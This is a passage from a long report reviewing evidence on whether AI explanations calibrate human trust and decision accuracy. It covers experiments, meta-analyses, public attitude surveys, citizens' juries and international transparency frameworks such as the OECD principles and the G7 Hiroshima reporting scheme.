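Someone who followed GPT-5.1 on every car would have F = 1 and R = 0, and would be right 75 per cent of the time without judging any prices. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will therefore raise their accuracy if the AI is better at the task than they are. Researchers have to look at F and R separately to find out whether an explanation also makes people better judges of the advice.

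Even these measures are incomplete. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that before people rely on an answer or reject it, they may suspect that it is wrong and may check it. Almost every study in their review measured reliance, but few measured suspicion directly, so researchers often know that people followed bad advice but not whether they doubted it. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In one experiment on choosing a car, people who searched with a language model were happier with the search even when their decisions were less accurate.

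### Stated trust rises slightly

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of just under 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring that figure gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4 per cent of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results section. "Weak" is more accurate, because their scale reserves "moderate" for correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

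The results also vary a lot around the average. About 78 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Judging by Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread, the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and nearly 0.4 in another.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figure. Atf and Lewis give two very different test statistics for what appears to be the same result. They also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews and observation, which seems inconsistent with their rule of excluding qualitative studies that reported no statistics. A correlation also doesn't show causation. People who like a system may give high ratings to both its explanations and their trust in it when the same questionnaire asks about both.

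Who made a system can matter more to users' trust than explanations of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation hardly affected their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company.

Experiments give better evidence that explanations cause the rise in trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without a description written by a language model. The description raised trust by 0.26 points and people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points, both on five-point scales. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. But Truss and colleagues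 measured understanding only by people's own ratings. A fluent description could produce the same ratings in people who had misread the chart, or whose trust in the model behind it was already too high.

Explanations can make people more confident in their answers without making those answers more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. The students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81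 after the explanation. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan found that persuasive but false explanations can keep trust high even when the AI's answer is wrong.

### Accuracy hardly changes

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combines experiments from 27 articles in which people had to classify cases. People who had AI advice with explanations classified cases much more accurately than people who had no AI (effect size 0.52), but only slightly more accurately than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations (effect size 0.09). Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice.

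These effect sizes are standardised differences:

$$g = \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy between people}}$$

An effect of 0.5 means that the two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. How many percentage points of correct decisions that represents depends on how much people differ. The middle column uses the standard deviation between participants in the car-price experiment, which was 11.5 percentage points. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, if scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, this would be 50 per cent.

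| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Effect size | Extra correct decisions per 100 | How often the person with explanations does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 6.0 | 64% |
| AI advice alone | 0.09 | 1.0 | 53% |
| AI advice alone, most reliable studies only | 0.05 | 0.6 | 51% |

Haag used a standard checklist to judge how far flaws in each study might have biased its results. Common problems were a poor description of how participants were put into groups and the removal of participants after the experiment had begun. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect rose with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in low-risk studies to 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The effect in the low-risk studies is not statistically significant. For a bank whose clerks make 10,000 decisions a year and differ as much as the participants did, it would mean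 about 60 more correct decisions a year, with a margin of error from about 50 fewer to 160 more.

An experiment would need between 3,000 and 4,000 participants to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.09, but most have no more than a few hundred. Some will miss the effect, and others will by chance report a large benefit or even a harm. This probably explains some of the conflicting results, although Haag also found real differences between studies.

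Explanations seem to increase people's stated trust in an AI more than they improve the accuracy of people's judgements. On Haag's scale, the correlation with trust that Atf and Lewis found would be an effect of about 0.4, more than four times the effect on accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the two reviews cover different studies and a correlation is not an experimental effect.

Haag found that feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Counterfactuals could still be useful in a refusal letter, because a refused applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, whereas participants in these experiments had to work out whether the AI was right. Most of the studies also used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about the readable models that Rudin recommends.

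### Following right advice and catching wrong advice

Explanations can make people rely on an AI more without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong. Participants who also read explanations from a language model followed the predictions more often overall, but their reliance on inaccurate predictions rose as much as their reliance on accurate ones, and sometimes more. Their decisions were no more accurate on average, and those who read persuasive explanations took longer to decide.

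The car-price experiment and one by Cohen and colleagues had different results on catching mistakes. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answers, and another also read its explanations.

| | Cars, advice only | Cars, with explanation | Law test, advice only | Law test, with explanation |
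|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Wrong advice corrected | 40.0% | 37.7% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| All decisions correct | 62.4% | 65.4% | 48.5% | 72.5% |

In the law test, explanations helped people accept good advice and correct bad advice. Students who read them scored well above the AI's 60 per cent. In the car test, explanations made people more willing to follow good advice. They corrected bad advice slightly less often, 37.7 per cent of the time compared with 40.0 per cent without explanations, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy rose by about three points because the AI was usually right. Participants would still have scored higher, at 75 per cent, if they had followed the AI every time. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to remove one.

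The most likely reason for the difference is that people can check some explanations more easily than others. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and may find the step that fails. An explanation of a car's price might mention a dent. A buyer can see the dent in the photograph but can't easily check how much it lowers the price. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that their explanations described how the AI reached its advice and added no new evidence about the car.

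The results from visual puzzles fit this account. Cohen and colleagues gave ten of these puzzles to another 100 students. Those who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2 per cent of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group with AI, though the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Describing a pattern of shapes in words may make it harder to check.

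But ease of checking cannot be the only reason. A third group in the law test also read written explanations of texts, but these came from human experts, and the group scored only 55.5 per cent. These students found the explanations less clear than those from ChatGPT-5, so the quality of the writing may also have mattered.

The law test was also much smaller. Its result on mistakes comes from four questions that the AI got wrong, with 80 decisions in each group. Students corrected the AI in 38 decisions with explanations and 22 without. Different questions might have given a different result. The car-price experiment had about 480 decisions in each group. Its results are consistent with explanations changing the correction rate by several percentage points in either direction, but not with a 20-point gain like the one in the law test. The participants also differed, since those in the law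 test were science and engineering students paid for each correct answer.

Mishra and colleagues also tested another kind of openness. Half of their participants saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall advice. Seeing the two verdicts conflict made no difference to people's decisions, although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. Seeing them agree made people less careful, cutting the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Yet the AI was right just as often when its verdicts conflicted as when they agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was not fully independent confirmation.

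Whether such a display helps depends on how often the AI is right. Across all the cars, seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7 per cent, up from 69.8) but less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8 per cent, down from 41.9). With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, this raises people's accuracy by about two percentage points. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by about half a point.

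Newer models may make far fewer mistakes than the AI in these experiments. If an AI were right 95 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, almost anything that encouraged them to follow it would appear to work. They would still miss more than half of the remaining mistakes, and in a hospital or a bank those might be the cases that matter most.

### Why the reviews disagree

The largest review is also more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents find papers and extract their results. By October 2026, the system had combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

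This does not contradict Haag's result, because the comparison is different. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that included AI explanations with experiments that did not. The two groups may have differed in many other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. For example, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI was better than people at the task. If researchers add explanations mostly when the AI is better, explanations will appear to help even if they do nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they call this part of their analysis exploratory.

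The automated method could also introduce errors, although checks on small samples were encouraging. A second AI agreed with 90 per cent of the system's first screening decisions and 83 per cent of its decisions after reading the papers. More seriously, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

How much AI explanations appear to help depends on the comparison. In the second puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students without AI solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, while those given a language model's answers and explanations solved about 57 per cent, a gain of more than 30 percentage points. But students who saw only the AI's answers did about as well, so there was no sign that the explanations helped. The AI was right on 60 per cent of the puzzles, so the students with explanations did slightly worse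 than if they had copied every answer. An advertiser, a design team and an employer considering automation could each cite a different one of these results.

The strictest standard is to compare people who have AI advice with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever does better. By that standard, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss of 0.35. Their earlier 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, had also found a loss, and explanations did not turn it into a gain.

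Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 studies from that earlier review had learned the right answers as they went along. Participants received this feedback in only ten studies. When people working with an AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better than either alone, beating the stronger of the two by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

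Explanations and feedback might work together because feedback can show people which explanations accompany bad advice. Suppose an AI that estimates car prices is wrong whenever its explanation relies heavily on mileage. Someone who learns the right price after each case can notice this and start to discount such advice. Without feedback, a bad explanation looks much like a good one, even to someone who has seen many of them.

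The evidence for this is still thin. The favourable figure comes from 24 results in four studies, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues adjusted for several such differences and the direction of the result stayed the same, but they agree that only experiments can establish whether feedback is the cause. Haag's review left out studies that gave explanations only after a decision, to help people with the next case, so it could not have captured some of this learning.

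If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations will help least where outcomes appear late or never. In lending, a clerk finds out only after months or years whether an approved borrower repays, and by then he has probably forgotten the explanation. He never finds out whether an applicant he refused would have repaid, so he could work with explanations for ten years and learn very little about when to believe them.

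### When explanations calibrate trust

An explanation calibrates trust if it leads people to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. The law test suggests it can do this when it contains something people can check against material in front of them. When they can't, the explanation mostly gives them another reason to agree with the advice.

Links to sources make checking easier in principle. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that sources and visible inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. However, *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that few people open the links. A chatbot's links also often fail to support what it has written.

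Telling people where an AI tends to fail looks more promising than just warning them that it can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But descriptions of a system's particular weaknesses helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. The bank clerk could use such a description without having to follow the model's reasoning.

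A system can also state how confident it is, but this helps only if its confidence is reliable. In the law test, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw these probabilities scored 47.0 per cent, no better than those who saw only the answers. In the visual puzzles, where the probabilities were more spread out, students who saw them corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, more than any other group, though the difference could have been due to chance.

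Some designers try to make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, for example by adding an extra step. Mishra and colleagues report that this reduces reliance on wrong advice but takes more effort. Busy workers may resent that effort, and their managers may object to the extra time.

Good explanations sometimes lower users' trust by revealing a product's faults. If a company judges its explanations by how much users trust the product, it will tend to discard these and keep the ones that reassure users.

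A bank could test its explanations on a few hundred old loans whose outcomes it knows, including plenty that the model got wrong. It would ask clerks to decide these loans again, showing explanations to only half of the clerks. If those clerks rate the model more highly than the others do but overrule no more of its mistakes, the explanations have increased their trust without improving their judgement.

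## What the public asks for and what moves its trust

A bank clerk who uses a credit model may form a view of it after enough cases. The applicant never sees the model, so she can't compare its advice with her own judgement, and she may not even know it exists. Her trust shows in other ways, such as whether she applies, accepts a refusal, complains, or votes for politicians who want to restrict such systems. Governments that hope transparency will build public trust usually have people like her in mind, so experiments on users only partly show whether it will.

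### What the surveys measure

The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries and was conducted online between November 2024 and January 2025. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its owner had safeguards such as human oversight or independent assurance. This prominent finding suits the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which sells advice and assurance and paid for the study together with the University of Melbourne. The university's researchers ran the study independently.

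Forty-six per cent of people said they were at least "somewhat willing" to trust AI, compared with 52 per cent for AI in healthcare and 42 per cent for AI in human resources. More people (58 per cent) agreed that AI systems were trustworthy, so some people consider AI trustworthy but don't want to depend on it.

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as willingness to rely on a system's output or to share information with it. This definition fits someone deciding whether to use a chatbot better than it fits the loan applicant, because the bank relies on the output and already has her data. They also asked whether people accept or approve of the use of AI, which is closer to her position, and 72 per cent accepted it at least moderately. People rated AI's technical ability more highly (65 per cent) than its safety, fairness and effect on people (52 per cent).

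Willingness to trust AI ranged from 79 per cent in Nigeria to 25 per cent in Finland, and averaged 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. The samples probably exaggerate this gap. As Lucau and colleagues point out, the online panels in emerging economies contain too many young, urban and university-educated people, and young and educated people trust AI more everywhere. Gillespie and colleagues still found differences between the two groups after adjusting for age and education, but this adjustment can't correct for the absence of people who never go online.

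Surveys from 2026 show more unease. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) describes a public on both sides of the Atlantic that is "more wary than wowed" and also distrusts the executives who promote AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and concludes that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. But Pew asked about concern, which can exist alongside trust. People can fear AI because they trust it to work well, and 71 per cent of respondents expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

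*AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that the latest yearly survey by the public-relations firm Edelman put trust in AI at 32 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in Britain, but above 70 per cent in China and India. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), from the polling company Ipsos, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common worldwide, and often felt by the same people.

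### Wanting transparency

People regularly tell researchers that they want more openness. *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, November 2026) reports on a study in which the public wanted more insight into how governments use AI. This is a good reason for governments to provide that insight, but it does not show that people would trust them more afterwards.

People can ask for more information in a survey without having to spend time reading it. In 2021 the research company BritainThinks held long discussions about algorithms with members of the public on behalf of the British government. Its report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, records that some participants became more pragmatic about what they would read once they had explored what such information looks like. The government's own account, *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency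 in the public sector* (2021), reports that people were content with information they could look up for low-risk uses, but for high-risk uses they also wanted to be given the basic facts without having to ask. Officials can use this distinction to decide whom to notify, which makes it more useful to them than a percentage in favour of transparency.

A demand for information can also be a sign of distrust. A bank customer asks for more paperwork once she begins to suspect her bank. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues could compare with a 2022 survey, the share of people who said that safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI had risen from 72 to 80 per cent by late 2024, while the share willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52 to 43 per cent. The rise in the first figure therefore doesn't show that trust will recover once the safeguards exist.

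People's preferences also don't reliably predict their reactions. In the experiment with news articles, most readers preferred the detailed notice about AI, although it made them less inclined to subscribe. Some people may want information published mainly so that a journalist or a regulator can read it, and they could be right to want this even if they never read it themselves.

### When people have to choose

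Researchers learn more about people's priorities by making them give something up. They did this with two British citizens' juries in 2019 and in a series of mostly American experiments in 2022, all before ChatGPT was released. The participants had far less experience of AI than people have now, so the results are best read as a record of how people reasoned about the choice.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In one, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only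 made recommendations. In later representative samples, the average rating was 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain.

Nussberger and colleagues then varied the circumstances of five decisions, including allocating vaccines and hiring. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. Yet when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they favoured accuracy, especially in those circumstances. These findings are compatible, since someone whose life might be saved by a vaccine has more reason to want an explanation, and even more reason to want the right decision.

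The juries had longer to think. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how 36 people in Manchester and Coventry, 18 in each city, spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question. Each juror received £500. The American Jefferson Center, which developed the method in the 1970s, designed the juries with a British partner, and the sponsors included Britain's data protection regulator. Jurors chose between three systems in four situations:

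| Jurors choosing each system | Diagnosing a stroke | Matching a kidney to a patient | Selecting job applicants | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the stroke case, the jurors thought mainly of lives saved, and they had heard evidence that few patients ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Outside medicine, they saw more value in explanations that help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. These reasons seem to explain the votes better than high stakes alone, since a criminal case can matter as much to someone as a stroke. A patient and a hospital usually both want a correct diagnosis, but a defendant may need to challenge what the court believes about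 him.

One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. This is persuasive for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who has waited for years and sees it go to someone else might well ask how the decision was made, and so might a borrower who is refused a loan.

The juries were small, and they sometimes disagreed despite hearing the same evidence. On job applicants, Manchester split its votes equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. The organisers set the accuracy levels to produce a clear choice, not to match real systems. If Rudin is right that a readable model often predicts just as well from tables of facts, a bank does not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. It would then be wrong to cite the juries as public consent to an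 opaque credit model.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

The juries show what people would choose for a system in general. To test how people feel after a decision goes against them, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court, with help from AI, had ruled against them (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, press release, November 2026). One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

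On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. These differences are large, but the midpoint of the scale is 4, so the explanations moved people from distrust to roughly neutral, a smaller change than the release's headline implies. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

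Appeals are how courts find their mistakes, but they also cost money and delay other cases, so a court administrator might welcome fewer of them. Losers who understand a correct ruling may also be spared a hopeless appeal. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people lose such cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. If explanations cut the share who appeal from 60 to 45 per cent, whether or not the ruling is right, the courts avoid 135 appeals against correct rulings, but 15 more wrong rulings stand. A good explanation would discourage appeals against the 900 correct rulings and encourage appeals against the 100 wrong ones, because it would show people what to contest.

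According to the release, the experiment varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was right, so it can't separate these effects. The content of the explanation may have mattered little. A general account of how an AI works gives the loser almost nothing to help her find an error in her own case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the recommendation did. Consistent with this, the researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

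A court that explains itself treats people with more respect than one that doesn't, and that is worth having even if nothing else changes. But a court could send an equally respectful letter about a bad system. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations help people feel that a process is fair. Showing that the process is fair requires separate evidence. Real litigants, with a lawyer and something to lose, may also react differently from people responding to an imagined case.

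The Oxford scholar Zeynep Pamuk objects more broadly to relying on explanations for individuals. She argues that counterfactuals and transparency promise to empower people but leave them dependent in problematic ways and change the balance of power between experts, officials and the public. She wants explanations that the public can understand and that cover the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that distribution. Individual explanations can hide an unfair pattern, as with the self-employed borrowers, and if fewer people appealed, a higher court would have fewer chances to notice it.

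### What moves trust

Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model to find out which attitudes best predict trust in AI. A larger number in the table means a stronger link to trust, after adjusting for the other attitudes.

| What people believe | Link with trust in AI | Direct link with acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laws are adequate, and those who develop and use AI will serve the public | 0.62 | 0.17 |
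| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| They understand AI and can use it | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Gillespie and colleagues call the top row the strongest driver of trust. It may be, but a strong link is unsurprising, because confidence that technology companies, hospitals and the government will all use AI in the public interest is nearly the same as trust in AI. All the answers also come from one questionnaire, and people who already trust AI may for that reason think the laws are good enough. The top row combines opinions about laws with opinions about institutions, so it can't show which matters more. The model has no separate item for transparency. The closest item is how well people feel they understand AI, which is weakly linked to trust.

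**Experience of use.** People who use AI more tend to trust it more (a correlation of 0.48), but people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, trust fell as use spread, although companies had hoped that wide use would bring acceptance. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 per cent, while the share of people who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues think that users had learned about AI's limits. If so, some of the lost trust was misplaced, and its loss was an improvement. Use also does little to explain the trust of people who don't know they are dealing with AI. Nearly half of those surveyed did not know that social media use AI, although nine in ten were on social media.

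**The maker's motives.** People in the Melbourne survey had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments to develop and use AI for the public good. In emerging economies, 84 per cent had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64 per cent in advanced economies. Opinion of AI companies looks worse in 2026. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. Staunstrup cites a poll for the American broadcaster CNBC in which most people aged 18 to 34 did not trust nine leading AI executives to act responsibly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the problem a crisis of trust, in which people suspect companies and governments of inventing new ways to deceive them.

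This explanation fits the finding that Viennese residents trusted a carbon calculator because researchers had made it. It also creates a problem for company disclosures, since people who doubt a firm's motives have reason to doubt its documents. An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving everyone the same system and the same description of how it works, attributed to a university for some people and to a technology company for others.

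**Regulation.** In the Melbourne survey, 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation and 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. But most people did not know which laws applied to AI, so their answers reflect an impression of the law. Denmark and Romania are both subject to the EU's AI Act, yet Lucau and colleagues found that Romanians rated the safeguards as more adequate than Danes did (4.2 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Regulation also cannot easily explain the recent decline in trust, because people's average rating of the laws across the 17 countries was the same in 2024 as in 2022. A law might still make AI more trustworthy by forcing companies to correct faults, even if the public never heard of it.

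**General trust in institutions.** People who trust their state don't necessarily trust AI. In spring 2026, 67 per cent of Danes and 25 per cent of Romanians tended to trust their parliament, yet Romanians had trusted AI slightly more in the earlier Melbourne survey (4.1 against 3.8). Romania's sample contained more graduates, which may account for some of the difference. Danes also used generative AI far more (48.4 per cent against 17.8 per cent, according to official EU statistics), so greater use didn't go with greater trust in this comparison either. Two countries can't rule out a general link between the two kinds of trust. In a Danish survey cited by Lucau and colleagues, only 15 per cent of people were comfortable with AI recommendations in law and public casework, compared with 40 per cent for job applications and customer service.

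Trust in a particular government can still affect whether people believe what it publishes. The research centre AP-NORC (2026) and the data organisation USAFacts asked Americans whether they had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, a period that included a change of president, the share who did rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. Agencies are unlikely to have become much more open towards one party and much less open towards the other. If an agency had published an honest register of its algorithms, Democrats would have been readier to believe it in 2024, and Republicans in 2026.

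## International principles and company reporting

A bank in Vienna can run its customer service on a chatbot built in California, so no single legislature can require disclosure of everything the bank's customers might want to know. Since 2019, international bodies have tried to agree on what companies everywhere should disclose about AI. Most of these agreements are voluntary and become binding only if a government writes them into law or a buyer includes them in a contract.

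### One principle and its qualifying words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, and Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability. In the version revised in 2024, anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system should provide information for four purposes:

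1. to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what they can and cannot do
2. to make people aware that they are dealing with AI, including at work
3. to help those affected understand an output, through plain information about the data, factors or logic behind it
4. to let people challenge an output that harms them.

All of this information need only be "meaningful", "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". The third purpose also applies only "where feasible and useful". A bank with an opaque model could reply that explaining a refusal is not feasible, and the recommendation appoints nobody to decide whether the bank is right.

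The 2024 revision added the feasibility condition. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an output were supposed to get plain information about its factors and logic so that they could challenge it. The revision also added capabilities, limitations and data sources to the list, but it weakened the commitment to explain factors and logic, which matters most to a refused borrower. The drafters may have been thinking of language models, for which nobody can yet give a reliable account of the factors behind an answer. The fourth purpose, enabling people to challenge an output, still has no feasibility condition. The EU's highest court held in CK's case that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it. If so, a bank that takes the fourth purpose seriously still has to explain its refusals.

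OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so applicants cannot sue to enforce them. The OECD treats them as a political commitment and expects adhering governments to do their best to follow them. It tracks their progress partly through an online database of national AI policies, which countries can update themselves. A committee also reports to the OECD's governing council. In 2024 it concluded that governments were implementing the AI recommendation, which remained fully relevant. The next report is due by 2029, and later ones may be ten years apart, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

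A national strategy listed in a database shows that a government has a policy, but lenders in that country may still refuse a borrower without giving reasons. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares AI rules around the world and finds that governments with the same worries about opacity have chosen different requirements. For example, American, South Korean and European lenders owe a refused applicant quite different explanations. Because Principle 1.3 is compatible with all three approaches, it was easy for governments to accept but constrains them very little.

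### The G7 questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has tried to find out what companies do in practice. Its Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code gave outsiders no way to see who was following it, so in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find one. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025 and works as follows:

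1. An organisation volunteers. It may develop models, build products on them or simply use them.
2. It completes an online questionnaire based on the 11 actions. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the topics are risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests.
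3. The OECD publishes the answers and lists the organisation on its website.
4. Anyone can read the answers and compare them. The OECD also analyses them as a group from time to time.
5. The OECD encourages the organisation to update its report every year.

No outsider checks the answers against the organisation's files or models at any of these steps. CADE notes that the OECD itself says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A company could write that outside experts test all its models, and readers could not find out how long the experts had or what they found. The scheme also gives no reader the right to ask a follow-up question, so it lacks the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

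Participation in the scheme has grown slowly. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in April 2025, and 25 organisations had published one by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The first group included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the scheme reached several of the most important AI companies.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the reports in September 2025. In its summary, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and AI tools that help people examine how models behave. Organisations differed widely in which risks concerned them and how they identified risks. The OECD also saw signs of a "cultural shift towards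 voluntary transparency".

Reports from twenty volunteers are weak evidence of a cultural shift, because organisations with poor practices had the least reason to take part. The analysis shows only how the organisations that volunteered describe their own work. Their varied approaches also make the reports harder to compare, although comparison is one of the scheme's main purposes. The OECD does not grade the reports, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scorers who decide whether an answer deserves a point.

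The OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version of the questionnaire on 28 May. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use them, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations had already promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's next *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* review will include reports received by 1 September 2026.

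The wider membership could make the reports more useful to the public. A bank could now describe how it uses a model it has bought, which concerns its customers more directly than the developer's research programme does. But a form that suits a school or a small start-up is unlikely to get much more information from the largest developers, and still nobody checks the answers.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

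The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drawn up the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. It opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Each country that joins must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", including measures for identifying AI-generated content (treaty article reproduced by LexBlog).

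Other articles require countries to ensure that organisations document systems that could significantly affect human rights and that, where appropriate, affected people can get enough of this information to contest a decision. People must also be able to complain to an authority. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI is weaker, since countries need only "seek to ensure" it.

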